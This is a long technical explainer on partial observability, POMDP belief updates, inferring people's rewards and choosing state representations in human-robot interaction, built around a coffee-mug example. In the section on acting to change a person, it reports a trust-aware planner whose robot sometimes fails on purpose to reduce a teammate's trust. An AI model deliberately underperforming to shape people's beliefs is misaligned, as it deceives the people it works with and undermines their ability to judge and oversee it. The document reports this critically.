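# Partial observability and the choice of representation in human-robot interaction

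## What do the robot and the person fail to see?

Partial observability means that an agent must act without direct access to the full state of the world. Every robot has this problem. Its sensors are noisy, objects block one another from view, and some of what matters never shows in an image. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives a pedestrian's intentions and the centre of mass of an irregular object as examples. A person who works beside the robot has the same problem with different senses. In human-robot interaction, the study of robots that work for and with people, the robot is limited by what the person sees as well as by what it senses itself, because it usually has to learn what counts as doing the job well from the person, who judges by what they happened to see.

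### States, rewards and policies

The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next and how good it is. An action is something the agent can do to change the state or learn about it. A reward is a number that scores a single state or step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Rewards are usually discounted, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

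*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) builds on the simplest model of this kind, the Markov decision process. This model consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that gives the expected reward of each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so knowing more of the past would not improve the prediction. The agent always knows which state it is in, though it may be quite unsure what its actions will do.

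Suppose a robot has to carry an opaque mug across a room, and the mug is equally likely to be full or empty. Carrying it upright gives a reward of 4 in either case. Carrying it fast gives 10 if the mug is empty and −20 if it is full, because the coffee spills. A robot that could see into the mug would carry it fast when empty and upright when full. This robot has only a camera that reports steam with probability 0.6 if the mug is full and 0.1 if it is empty.

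### Noise and aliasing

An observation is what an agent's sensors or senses deliver at one moment, and the agent's history is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. A robot's observations can be noisy or aliased.

The steam camera is noisy. A full mug sometimes gives "steam" and sometimes "no steam", but it gives them in different proportions from an empty one, so enough looks will settle the matter. Aliasing is the case of two different states that produce the same observations. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" for something they ran into with systems that attend to only a few objects at a time: the system's internal picture lumped together situations that called for different actions, and this destabilised its learning. (Usage is loose. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* lists "perceptual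 aliasing" and "hidden state" as names for the whole problem of incomplete observation, noise included.)

*Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) measures how much two states differ in the observations they produce. The distance α is the sum, over all possible observations, of the absolute difference between each observation's probabilities in the two states. For the mug, α is |0.6 − 0.1| + |0.4 − 0.9| = 1.0. The paper proves that a number of looks proportional to 1/α², with further factors for the number of states and observations, is enough to tell the states apart. Halving α quadruples this bound, and when α is zero, no number of looks is enough.

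A robot can also learn where it is by moving. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares, where the third is a recognisable goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts on one of those three with equal probability. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If a wall at either end blocks the move, it stays where it is. If it still does not see the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second move east with the same result, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot could never tell these squares apart by standing still, but moving helps because they have different neighbours.

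So permanent aliasing needs a stricter definition than "looks the same". *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) studies one called trace equivalence. Two states are trace equivalent if every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities over sequences of observations from both, so nothing the robot does can tell them apart. Whether two states meet this definition depends on the robot's body as much as on the world. A full and an empty mug may be permanently aliased for a robot whose only sensor is a poor camera, but easy to distinguish for one that can feel the weight in its gripper.

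Even permanent aliasing is not always harmful. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that a fixed rule from observations to actions can be right in every state exactly when each group of states that look alike shares at least one valid action. Whether the mug meets this condition depends on the definition of "valid". If an action is valid when it spills nothing, carrying the mug upright is valid in both states, and the robot can manage without knowing what is in the mug. If an action is valid only when it earns the highest available reward, carrying upright is valid only for a full mug (4 against −20) and carrying fast only for an empty one (10 against 4), so the two states share no valid action.

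### The POMDP and the belief update

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model of one agent choosing actions without seeing the state. It adds observations to the Markov decision process. Lauri and colleagues' version also includes a discount factor, a starting belief and, for tasks of fixed length, the number of steps.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the mug example |
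|---|---|---|
| S | the states | full, empty |
| A | the actions | look, carry upright, carry fast |
| T(s′ \| s, a) | probability of next state s′ after action a in state s | looking leaves the mug as it was |
| R(s, a) | reward for action a in state s | upright: 4; fast: 10 if empty, −20 if full |
| Ω | the possible observations | "steam", "no steam" |
| O(o \| s′, a) | probability of observation o on reaching s′ by action a | "steam": 0.6 if full, 0.1 if empty |
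| γ | the discount factor | 1, so delay costs nothing |
| b₀ | the starting belief | 0.5 full, 0.5 empty |

A belief is a probability distribution over states, given the history. After action a and observation o, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′, by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / η

The sum over s gives the probability of being in s′ after the action by adding up the probabilities of reaching s′ from each state s, each weighted by the old belief b(s). Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states in which this observation was likely. Dividing by η, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

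When the robot only looks at the mug, nothing moves, so the sum has no effect on the belief and only O changes it. Suppose the camera reports steam. The product for "full" is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and for "empty" 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. These add up to 0.35, so the belief that the mug is full becomes 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.857. If the camera reports no steam, the products are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the belief falls to 0.20 / 0.65 = 0.308. Steam is strong evidence of a full mug, but its absence is weaker evidence of an empty one, because a full mug shows no steam on four looks in ten.

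A second "no steam", if independent of the first, lowers the belief to 0.08 / 0.485 = 0.165. Observations are often less independent than this assumes. If the lens has fogged over, the second look only repeats the first, and the belief should stay at 0.308. The remedy within the model is to include the fog in the state, because the state by definition includes whatever matters for what the robot will see next.

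Suppose the robot now has a camera that reports steam with the same probability p in both states. After "steam" the belief is 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5p) = 0.5, and after "no steam" the 1 − p terms cancel in the same way. The belief stays at 0.5 however many times the robot looks, and better image processing would not help. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, call POMDPs "pathological" when their observations contain no information to distinguish the hidden states. They prove that under a condition they call "weakly revealing", which rules out such cases, an agent can learn a near-optimal policy from a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the computation can still be intractable.

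Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the agent should keep the whole probability distribution over states, not just the most probable state, because a lost agent may do better to ask for directions than to act on its best guess. It can tell that it is lost only from the spread of its belief. A properly computed belief also contains all the information in the history about the present state, so a robot can plan using the belief alone.

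The latest observation, by contrast, is a poor substitute for the history. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) note in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* that two histories ending in the same observation can leave different beliefs, and therefore different expected rewards. An action's expected reward is the average of its rewards across states, weighted by the belief in each state. In the mug example, the belief that the mug is full is 0.727 after "steam, no steam", and carrying it fast has an expected reward of −11.8. After "no steam, no steam", the belief is 0.165 and the expected reward is 5.1. Because both histories end in "no steam", a reward model that reads only the last camera report has to give both the same score.

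### Learning the reward from a person

So far the rewards of 4, 10 and −20 have simply been given. In practice somebody has to supply them, and people are bad at writing down reward functions that lead to the behaviour they want in every situation. Researchers therefore have robots infer the reward from what people do. A person can demonstrate the task, correct the robot by pushing its arm, or compare two trajectories and pick the better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that all of these, and even switching the robot off, fit one description: the person chooses an option c from a set of options, each of which corresponds to something the robot could do, and chooses roughly according to the reward r. "Roughly" has a precise meaning here. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential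 of their value times a constant β:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ_c′ exp(β r(c′))

At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. At β = 0.1, a person who knows that the mug is full carries it upright with probability 0.92. A person who knows that it is empty carries it fast, the better option, with probability 0.65, because the two options are closer in value (10 and 4).

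The robot again uses Bayes' rule, this time to infer the person's rewards from their actions, with possible rewards in place of possible states. Suppose it thinks a person is equally likely to mind spills, with the rewards above, or not to mind them, in which case carrying fast earns 10 whatever is in the mug. It then sees someone carry a full mug upright, and both of them know the mug is full. People who mind spills do this with probability 0.92 and the others with probability 0.35, so the robot's belief that this person minds spills rises from 0.5 to 0.72.

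The robot's inference depends heavily on β. If the robot had assumed β = 1, the same single choice would have moved its belief to 0.998. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inference. This makes sense because the robot then treats a slip as a considered decision.

People may not be Boltzmann-rational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the model is convenient and has a theoretical pedigree, but notes that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) raises a more worrying objection. People err systematically, in the same direction each time, and a model that cannot explain their behaviour when the reward is known will not recover the right reward when it is unknown. The formula is best treated as a working assumption, but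 it already helps the robot a good deal.

### Three ways for the two views to differ

In that calculation, both parties knew that the mug was full. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which also uses a coffee mug as its example, assumes that neither the robot nor the person knows the full state. Each has a history of its own observations of the same events and condenses it into a representation, a summary on which to act or judge. The person gives feedback based on their representation, and the robot interprets that feedback using its own.

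The robot may see less than the person. Suppose the person poured the coffee and knows the mug is full, while the robot's camera can't show what is in the mug and the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to its being full. The person carries the mug upright. The person could be someone who minds spills carrying a full mug, or someone being needlessly careful with an empty one. The robot's belief that the person minds spills therefore rises only to 0.64. It would have risen to 0.72 if the robot had known the mug was full.

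The person may see less than the robot. Suppose the robot lifts a mug, senses that it is empty, and moves off quickly. A person across the room cannot tell that the mug is empty and presses the stop button, worried about a spill on the carpet. If the robot assumes the person knows the mug is empty, it will wrongly infer that they dislike fast movement even with an empty mug.

In other cases, the robot and the person each know something the other does not. For example, the robot may know the weight of the mug, while the person knows that the floor behind the counter is wet. Neither view contains the other, so they can't be ranked. The right way to carry the mug may depend on both facts, in which case neither can work it out until one communicates what it knows to the other.

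## How does a robot plan when the state, or the person's goal, is hidden?

A robot that can't see into the mug must decide how to carry it based on b, its belief that the mug is full. Carrying upright earns 4 whatever b is, and carrying fast earns −20b + 10(1 − b) = 10 − 30b on average, so fast is better only when b is below 0.2. At the starting belief of 0.5, the robot should carry the mug upright. After one report of "no steam", b falls to 0.308 and carrying fast is worth only 0.8, so upright is still better. After a second, b falls to 0.165 and carrying fast is worth 5.1, so the robot should carry the mug fast.

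A robot with time for only one look gains nothing from it, because it will carry the mug upright whatever the camera reports. With two looks, there is a 0.485 probability that both reports are "no steam", in which case the robot carries the mug fast and earns 5.05 on average. Otherwise it carries the mug upright and earns 4. Its overall average is therefore 4.51, compared with 4 when it has only one look. To work out what a look is worth, the robot has to consider later looks and what it would do after each result.

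### Planning over beliefs

The robot can plan ahead from its current belief, b, without treating every possible history separately, which would be infeasible. This works because the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history. An action's expected reward and the probability of each next observation depend on the history only through b, and updating the belief requires nothing else from the past. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same prospects. For example, "steam, no steam" and "no steam, steam" both leave b at 0.727, so the robot doesn't need to store their order. Kaelbling and colleagues trace the result to Åström (1965) and Smallwood and Sondik (1973).

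The robot can treat its beliefs as the states of a new Markov decision process. It always knows its own belief, so nothing in this process is hidden. For the mug, the state is the number b, and looking changes it from 0.5 to 0.857 with probability 0.35, or to 0.308 with probability 0.65. An optimal policy for this process is also optimal for the original POMDP.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the robot's expected rewards are real if its model is correct, even though the robot seems to earn them merely for believing that things are going well. Their reason is that a belief computed from a correct model matches the true probabilities. A robot with the wrong steam probabilities will plan for rewards that it doesn't get.

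### The value of information

There are infinitely many beliefs, so the robot can't tabulate the best action for each. But a plan of fixed length has a simple form, which Kaelbling and colleagues call a policy tree: a first action, a branch for each possible observation, a second action at the end of each branch, and so on. Suppose the robot has no camera but can find out for certain whether the mug is full by weighing it, at a cost of 1. Three of its policy trees matter.

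| Plan | Earns if full | Earns if empty | Expected value at belief b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry upright | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Carry fast | −20 | 10 | 10 − 30b |
| Weigh, then carry upright if full and fast if empty | 3 | 9 | 9 − 6b |

Each plan's value is a straight line in b, because it is the average of two fixed numbers with weights b and 1 − b. The value function gives the best achievable value at each belief, so its graph follows whichever line is highest there. The maximum of a finite set of straight lines is piecewise linear and convex, meaning it only bends upwards. With more than two states, the lines become planes, but the argument is the same.

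At b = 0.5, weighing yields 6 and acting at once yields 4. Weighing is the best plan for any belief between 0.042 and 0.833. Outside that range, the robot is already sure enough that it does better by acting at once.

Convexity reflects the reward a robot loses by being uncertain. A robot that learned the contents without giving up any reward would earn 4b + 10(1 − b) on average, which is 7 at b = 0.5. Without the information it earns 4, so it should give up as much as 3 to find out. If it also has the free camera, it can do slightly better than weighing straight away by looking first and weighing only after "no steam", for an average of 6.05. After "steam" the belief is 0.857, and weighing is no longer worth giving up 1.

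Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example works in the same way, with higher stakes. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger placed at random. The best long-run policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, when the agent is about 97% confident of where it is. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five. In both cases it can follow the policy by keeping a running count, without computing a belief.

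### Why exact planning is intractable

The number of policy trees grows quickly with the number of steps. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 trees of one step, 27 of two steps, 2,187 of three and more than 14 million of four. Most of them are useless. Weighing the mug and then carrying it upright whatever the result earns 3 at every belief, so the robot can discard that tree. But a planner still has to find the useful trees, and there may be many. If the task has no fixed end, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces.

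Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that solving POMDPs exactly is intractable in the worst case. In *Efficient dynamic-programming updates in partially observable Markov decision processes* (1995), Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling found that even extending the exact value function by a single step is intractable for POMDPs in general. In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

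Approximate planners called point-based algorithms can handle hundreds of thousands of states in reasonable time because they work out good plans only for a sample of the beliefs the robot could reach.

### A shortcut that never pays for information

A cheaper approximation is QMDP, which comes from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). The planner first solves the easy problem in which the robot can see the state. This gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It then averages these values over the belief:

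Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a)

The formula accounts for the robot's present uncertainty but assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. Suppose the robot, again without a camera, can weigh the mug for a reward of −1, carry it, or wait for a reward of 0, with no discounting. QMDP gives waiting a value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, because it assumes the robot will know what is in the mug at the next step. Weighing gets a value of only 6, because its reward is 1 lower and the formula already treats the contents as known after any action. The robot therefore waits, but waiting leaves its belief at 0.5, so it makes the same choice at every step and waits forever.

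Discounting doesn't make the robot weigh the mug. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is worth 7γ and weighing is worth 7γ − 1, so waiting is always better than weighing. When γ is below 4/7, the robot carries the mug upright instead of waiting, but it still doesn't weigh it first.

Sutton and Barto note that QMDP can still work surprisingly well in many cases. It does so when the robot receives information without taking extra actions to get it, and a person busy with a task often provides information this way.

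### The person's goal as part of the state

The same mathematics applies when the hidden part of the state is a person's preference rather than a physical fact. Suppose the robot knows that the mug is full but not whether its owner minds spills. Carrying it fast gives a reward of −20 if the owner minds and 10 if not, and carrying it upright gives 4 either way. These are the same numbers as before, so the robot should again carry the mug fast only if its belief that the owner minds is below 0.2. If that belief starts at 0.5, asking the owner, which reduces the reward by 1, gives an expected reward of 6. The robot can also watch the owner instead of asking. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, an owner who minds spills carries a full mug fast with probability 0.08, and one who doesn't mind does so with probability 0.65. Seeing the owner carry a full mug fast once lowers the robot's belief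 from 0.5 to 0.11, which is low enough for the robot to carry it fast too.

A driverless car has the same problem with pedestrians, since it can see where they are but not where they are going. *Intention-Aware Motion Planning* (Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues) uses a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a POMDP that separates the visible parts of the state from the hidden ones, so the car needs a belief only about the hidden part. With 1,000 combinations of visible positions and speeds and four possible destinations, an ordinary POMDP needs 3,999 numbers to describe a belief, while this model needs three. The car updates its belief by observing how the pedestrian moves.

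They compared this planner in simulation with a car that updates the same belief but acts as if the most likely destination were certain. They ran 4,500 trials per setting and counted an accident whenever the car came too close to the pedestrian. At a zebra crossing with no noise in the car's motion, the planner reduced the accident rate from 4.8% to zero. In one run, the pedestrian's two possible paths overlapped for the first five seconds, so the belief was still roughly even. The car that assumed the most likely destination kept its speed, and a second later it could neither stop nor get past in time. The car that planned over the whole belief accelerated without first determining where the pedestrian was going, and was past before the pedestrian could reach the road.

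The advantage shrinks when pedestrians move less predictably. On a road without a crossing, the accident rate fell from 2.5% to 0.3% when pedestrians moved without noise, but only from 6.1% to 5.9% with medium noise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a narrow street with high noise, it fell from 4.0% to 3.2%, but the average time to get past rose from 18.4 to 21.9 seconds. The team also ran the planner on a robot golf cart among three pedestrians in a car park. The cart planned for each pedestrian separately and took the most cautious of the resulting actions. This showed that the method runs on a real vehicle, but one run is little evidence of how safe it is.

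### Helping without knowing the goal

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot and the robot helps. The robot usually guesses the person's goal and assists with that one, helping more as the guess becomes more certain. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead treats the goal as the hidden state of a POMDP. It uses QMDP, which it also calls hindsight optimisation, to help with all the likely goals at once. If three objects lie ahead of the arm, the robot can move forward before it knows which one the person wants.

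QMDP is a reasonable choice here because the person's constant joystick movements keep providing evidence about the goal, and a robot that kept stopping to ask would be irritating. The robot updates its belief from the joystick inputs alone. If it also counted the arm's movement as evidence, its own help towards one object would make it more confident that the person wanted that object.

Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. They were significantly faster with the POMDP system (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021). But their mean preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the older system) to 7 (prefer the POMDP system), although with so few people the difference from a neutral 4 was not statistically significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the POMDP system had a mind of its own. Some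 of those who preferred the older system had often steered against the robot's help.

Javdani and colleagues penalized the robot for departing from the person's commands, but this penalty evidently didn't capture everything people wanted from being in control. Better planning over goals can't fix that, because the problem is in the reward.

### Acting to learn about a person, or to change them

An autonomous car gets no joystick input from a neighbouring driver, so to learn how that driver will behave, it may have to act and watch the response. *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) has the car plan such probes, for example by edging towards another driver's lane to test their driving style. In simulation and in a user study, this worked significantly better than passive observation. Like weighing the mug, probing is done to gain information,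 and QMDP would never choose an action for that purpose. Unlike weighing the mug, probing puts some of the burden on the other driver, which the planner takes into account only if its reward function does.

A robot's actions can also change the hidden variable. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) treats a teammate's trust in the robot as hidden and learns from data how the robot's behaviour affects it. The planner chooses actions for the team's long-term performance. In the studies, the robot moved low-risk objects first to build trust, but it also sometimes failed on purpose. Maximising trust was not always best for the team, presumably because people who trust a robot too much let it attempt tasks it is likely to fail.

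Failing deliberately to correct a person's trust is uncomfortable because the person learns something false about that attempt, even if their overall trust ends up closer to the level the robot warrants. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) presents a later planner that covers intentions and capabilities as well as trust, and aims to align the person's and the robot's beliefs about all three. In the paper's experiments, this improved team performance and increased people's trust in the robot.

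### When nobody supplies the list of goals

In all of these planners, a designer chooses the hidden variables. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, point out that household robots which infer a person's goal usually need a complete list of possible goals, past actions labelled with the correct goals, and a model of how the person pursues each goal. They also tend to help only once their belief has settled on one goal, which may be too late to be useful.

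GAP builds its own list of goals. A language model sorts the actions in a household's activity logs into goals, such as making a cereal breakfast. For each goal, the system learns the order in which the person usually moves things. It then tracks the current goal with a particle filter, which approximates a belief using a large set of sampled guesses, and a separate network predicts which goals will come next. GAP scores possible actions with a rule of thumb rather than solving a POMDP. The score depends on the actions' timing, the steps that must come first, and whether the person has accepted similar help before.

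Patel and Chernova also tested two earlier systems that predict a person's next actions directly from past routines. On fixed recordings of people's behaviour, these scored 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed actions. When a language model decided whether the simulated person would accept, undo or redirect the robot's help, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. The second system created far more work than it saved. GAP scored 0.39 and saved a net 17.7% of the person's actions, compared with 44.4% for a robot that knew in advance what the person would do.

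The drop in the earlier systems' scores is a good reason to distrust tests on recorded behaviour. The evidence for GAP itself is weaker, because the test covered three simulated households and no real people, and the same language model both sorted the goals and simulated the person. However, GAP still performed best when the simulated person followed a fixed script.

### What these planners take as known

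A robot's belief can only divide probability among the possibilities the robot considers. Suppose a mug's owner doesn't mind spills but always carries the mug upright because of a sore wrist. The robot considers only whether the owner minds spills, and it assumes that an owner who minds carries a full mug upright with probability 0.92, and one who doesn't with probability 0.35. After watching the owner carry a full mug five times, it is 99% sure that the owner minds. More data makes it more confident in the wrong answer, and it has no reason to ask because it is already almost certain.

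Tests of these planners seldom expose this weakness. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also simulated a junction with four types of driver, including impatient and oblivious ones. Their planner did almost as well as one that knew the driver's type in advance, while planners that assumed the wrong type usually did badly. But every simulated driver belonged to one of the four types in the model, and none changed type during a run. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest modelling how intentions change as a possible extension.

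The planners also need a model of how a person with a given goal behaves, and the models in these studies leave out a lot. Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer as if the robot weren't helping, although some of their participants clearly adapted to the help and let the robot do most of the work. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues assume that the pedestrian knows the car's exact position and speed. A pedestrian looking at a phone may walk straight on because they haven't noticed the car. The planner can't represent this, so it must treat the missing reaction as chance or as a sign of where the pedestrian is heading.

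## What must a representation of past observations keep?

To compute a belief about the mug, the robot needs a list of states (full, empty) and a model of how often each one produces steam. A robot with cameras usually has neither, because nobody has listed the possible states of a kitchen or measured which images each one produces.

The robot can learn a model from data, but an inaccurate model can cause serious errors. Suppose the coffee is lukewarm, so a full mug shows steam on two looks in ten, but the robot still assumes six in ten. Each report of steam multiplies the robot's odds that the mug is full by 6, and each report of no steam multiplies them by 4/9. After ten looks with two reports of steam, its belief that the mug is full has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, so it carries a full mug fast.

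Zolnouri and Cayci trace such errors from the learned model, through the beliefs, to the reward that a robot infers from a person's preferences. They prove that the error in the beliefs stays bounded when (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) is below 1, where κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two states, and κ_Φ is the same for their observation probabilities. Roughly, the effect of past states has to fade quickly enough for old errors to fade too. For a mug that stays full or stays empty, this effect never fades, so κ_P is 0. With κ_Φ at 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, the product is 2.5, and the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though the lukewarm mug shows how errors can accumulate when it fails.

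The robot can also compress its history directly into a learned summary, without using the list of states. A representation φ_R is the function that maps a history h to a summary z = φ_R(h).

### Two conditions for a sufficient summary

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, call z an information state if it meets two conditions for every history h and action a:

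1. E[reward | h, a] = E[reward | z, a]
2. P(next z | h, a) = P(next z | z, a)

The summary z must predict the reward and its own next value as accurately as the whole history does. A robot that plans with such a summary does as well as one that plans with its entire history. Neither condition involves a hidden state, so the world can be a black box that takes in actions and gives out observations and rewards.

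The belief meets both conditions, and so, trivially, does the complete history. For the mug, a tally such as "one steam, two no steam" also works, because the order of independent looks doesn't matter. The robot can keep this tally without knowing the probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, and learn by trial which tallies make it safe to hurry. In a similar example from Subramanian and colleagues, on machine maintenance, the machine's condition after its last inspection or repair and the time since then together form an information state. An operator can record both without knowing how fast the machine wears out.

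Adding the second condition makes the robot remember what it will need later. If it sees someone pour coffee into the mug, then spends ten steps crossing the kitchen before picking the mug up, the contents don't affect the reward during those ten steps. A summary could therefore omit them during the crossing and still meet the first condition. But the summary at the moment of picking up has to include the contents, and the robot can't predict that summary from an earlier one that left them out. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so every summary since the pouring has to include them. On its own, the second condition doesn't ensure that a summary keeps any information, because a summary that is always 7 predicts its own next value perfectly.

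A stricter version of the second condition is often easier to check. It requires that the robot can compute the next z from the current z, its action and the new observation, and that z predicts the next observation. In a kitchen with a television, an information state can leave out the programme, because it affects neither the mug nor the reward, but a z that meets the stricter version has to include it to predict the next camera image.

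### Which situations can share a summary?

The same question arises when the robot observes the state fully but plans with a smaller set of states. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five rules for merging states, which they had set out in a 2006 paper. Each rule in the table allows every merger that the rules above it allow.

| Rule | Two states may merge if they agree on | Does planning with the merged states find the best policy? |
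|---|---|---|
| φ_model (bisimulation) | the reward of each action and the probability of reaching each merged state | yes |
| φ_Qπ | the value of each action under every policy | yes |
| φ_Q* | the value of each action if the robot acts optimally afterwards | yes |
| φ_a* | the best action and its value | yes |
| φ_π* | the best action | not always |

Bisimulation corresponds to the two conditions for an information state. Under bisimulation, a full mug of coffee can merge with a full mug of tea that earns the same rewards, 4 when carried upright and −20 when carried fast. A half-full mug that earns 4 upright and −5 fast can't merge with them under bisimulation, but it can under φ_a*, because only the value of the worse action differs. A small cup that earns 3 upright and −20 fast can merge with the full mugs only under φ_π*, because it has the same best action but a different value for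 it.

That last merger can lead to a wrong choice one step earlier. Suppose the robot has to fetch either the full mug or the small cup, and the mug is on a high shelf, with a penalty of 0.5 for reaching it. The mug is still the better choice, worth 3.5 after the penalty, while the cup is worth 3. A planner that has merged the two gives them the same value, so it fetches the cup to avoid the penalty. The merged states still allow the best policy, but they no longer contain the separate values the planner needs to find it.

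Learning by trial and error requires a little more of a representation than planning does. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, converges to an optimal policy under the first three rules. Under φ_a*, it may never converge unless the robot keeps its behaviour fixed while learning, and under φ_π*, it can converge to a bad policy.

### The price of an approximate summary

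Exact rules seldom help with real sensors. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that a rule for merging only identical situations is no use when no two are exactly alike. A robot therefore has to use a summary that meets the conditions approximately.

If the robot rounds its belief b to the nearest tenth, the stored belief can be off by up to 0.05, so its estimate of the reward for carrying fast, 10 − 30b, can be off by up to 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. The robot can lose at most 3 in a single decision, because it may overrate the action it picks by 1.5 and underrate the action it rejects by 1.5. The actual loss is often smaller. For example, after two reports of "no steam" the belief is 0.165, which the robot stores as 0.2. It then estimates the reward for carrying fast as 4, the same as for carrying upright, and loses 1.05 if it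 chooses upright.

Over a longer task the errors add up. Subramanian and colleagues write ε for the largest error in the predicted reward and δ for the largest distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next summary. For a task without a fixed end, they prove that

loss in value ≤ 2(ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

where ρ measures how much the estimated future value can vary from one summary to another. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ρ is half the range of the estimated values.

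If a robot carries mugs all day with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −20 and 10, its values span at most 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300, so ρ is at most 150. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the reward error contributes 2 to the bound and the prediction error contributes up to 27. A δ of 0.01 misplaces only half a percent of the probability, but it contributes more because a wrong next summary affects all the rewards the robot expects afterwards. For merged states, this bound is tighter than the earlier one by Abel and colleagues by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is ten here.

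The guarantee has a weakness in practice because ε and δ are worst cases over all histories, while training reduces the average error over the histories the robot has met. If a summary fails only on the one morning when somebody puts a lid on the mug, its training error is small but its ε is large.

### Predictions in place of hidden states

Another way to avoid listing the states is to describe a situation by what the robot would observe if it took various actions. Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed this in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001). Their summary of past observations, called a predictive state representation, consists of the probabilities that predictions such as "if I look now, I will see steam" are correct.

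For the mug, it is enough to keep q, the probability that the next look shows steam. At the starting belief, q is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. In general q = 0.1 + 0.5b, where b is the probability that the mug is full, so q and b carry the same information. The robot can update q without any notion of full or empty. In a large log of double looks at mugs, 35% of the pairs begin with steam and 18.5% show steam twice, so after one "steam" the new q is 0.185 / 0.35 = 0.529. Updating b to 0.857 gives the same answer, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.857 is also 0.529. The robot should carry the mug fast when q is below 0.2, and it can find this threshold by trial, again without any notion of full or empty.

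*Predictive Representations of State* shows that every system, like the mug, has a linear representation of this kind, in which the probability of any other future observations is a weighted sum of the stored predictions. This representation needs no more predictions than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states. Finding the right predictions is harder. In *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, Wolfe, James and Singh (2008) judged that learning exact representations could not scale to complex systems, so they worked on approximate ones.

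These predictions concern only observations, so they can miss information that affects the reward. Suppose the robot watches someone pour coffee into a mug and put a lid on it, and the robot has no sensor for weight or spills. Nothing it observes later will depend on the mug's contents. A summary made only of predictions about observations can therefore omit that the coffee was poured, even though the reward still depends on it. An information state has to keep this fact because its first condition requires it to predict the reward.

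### When the history reveals the state

In some problems, each observation can come from only one state, so the robot can recover the state from its latest observation alone. Theorists call these block problems. For example, thousands of different images may show a full mug from above, in different light and from different angles, but none of them could show an empty one. The robot only has to learn which images show the same state.

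A problem is m-step decodable when the last m observations and the actions between them identify the state. A robot can't see what is in a mug from the side, but if it looks over the rim at least once every m steps, its last m observations will show what is in it. The robot can then treat each window of m steps as a state and use ordinary methods for fully observed problems, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with m. With three possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 47,000 windows of six steps and 60 million of ten.

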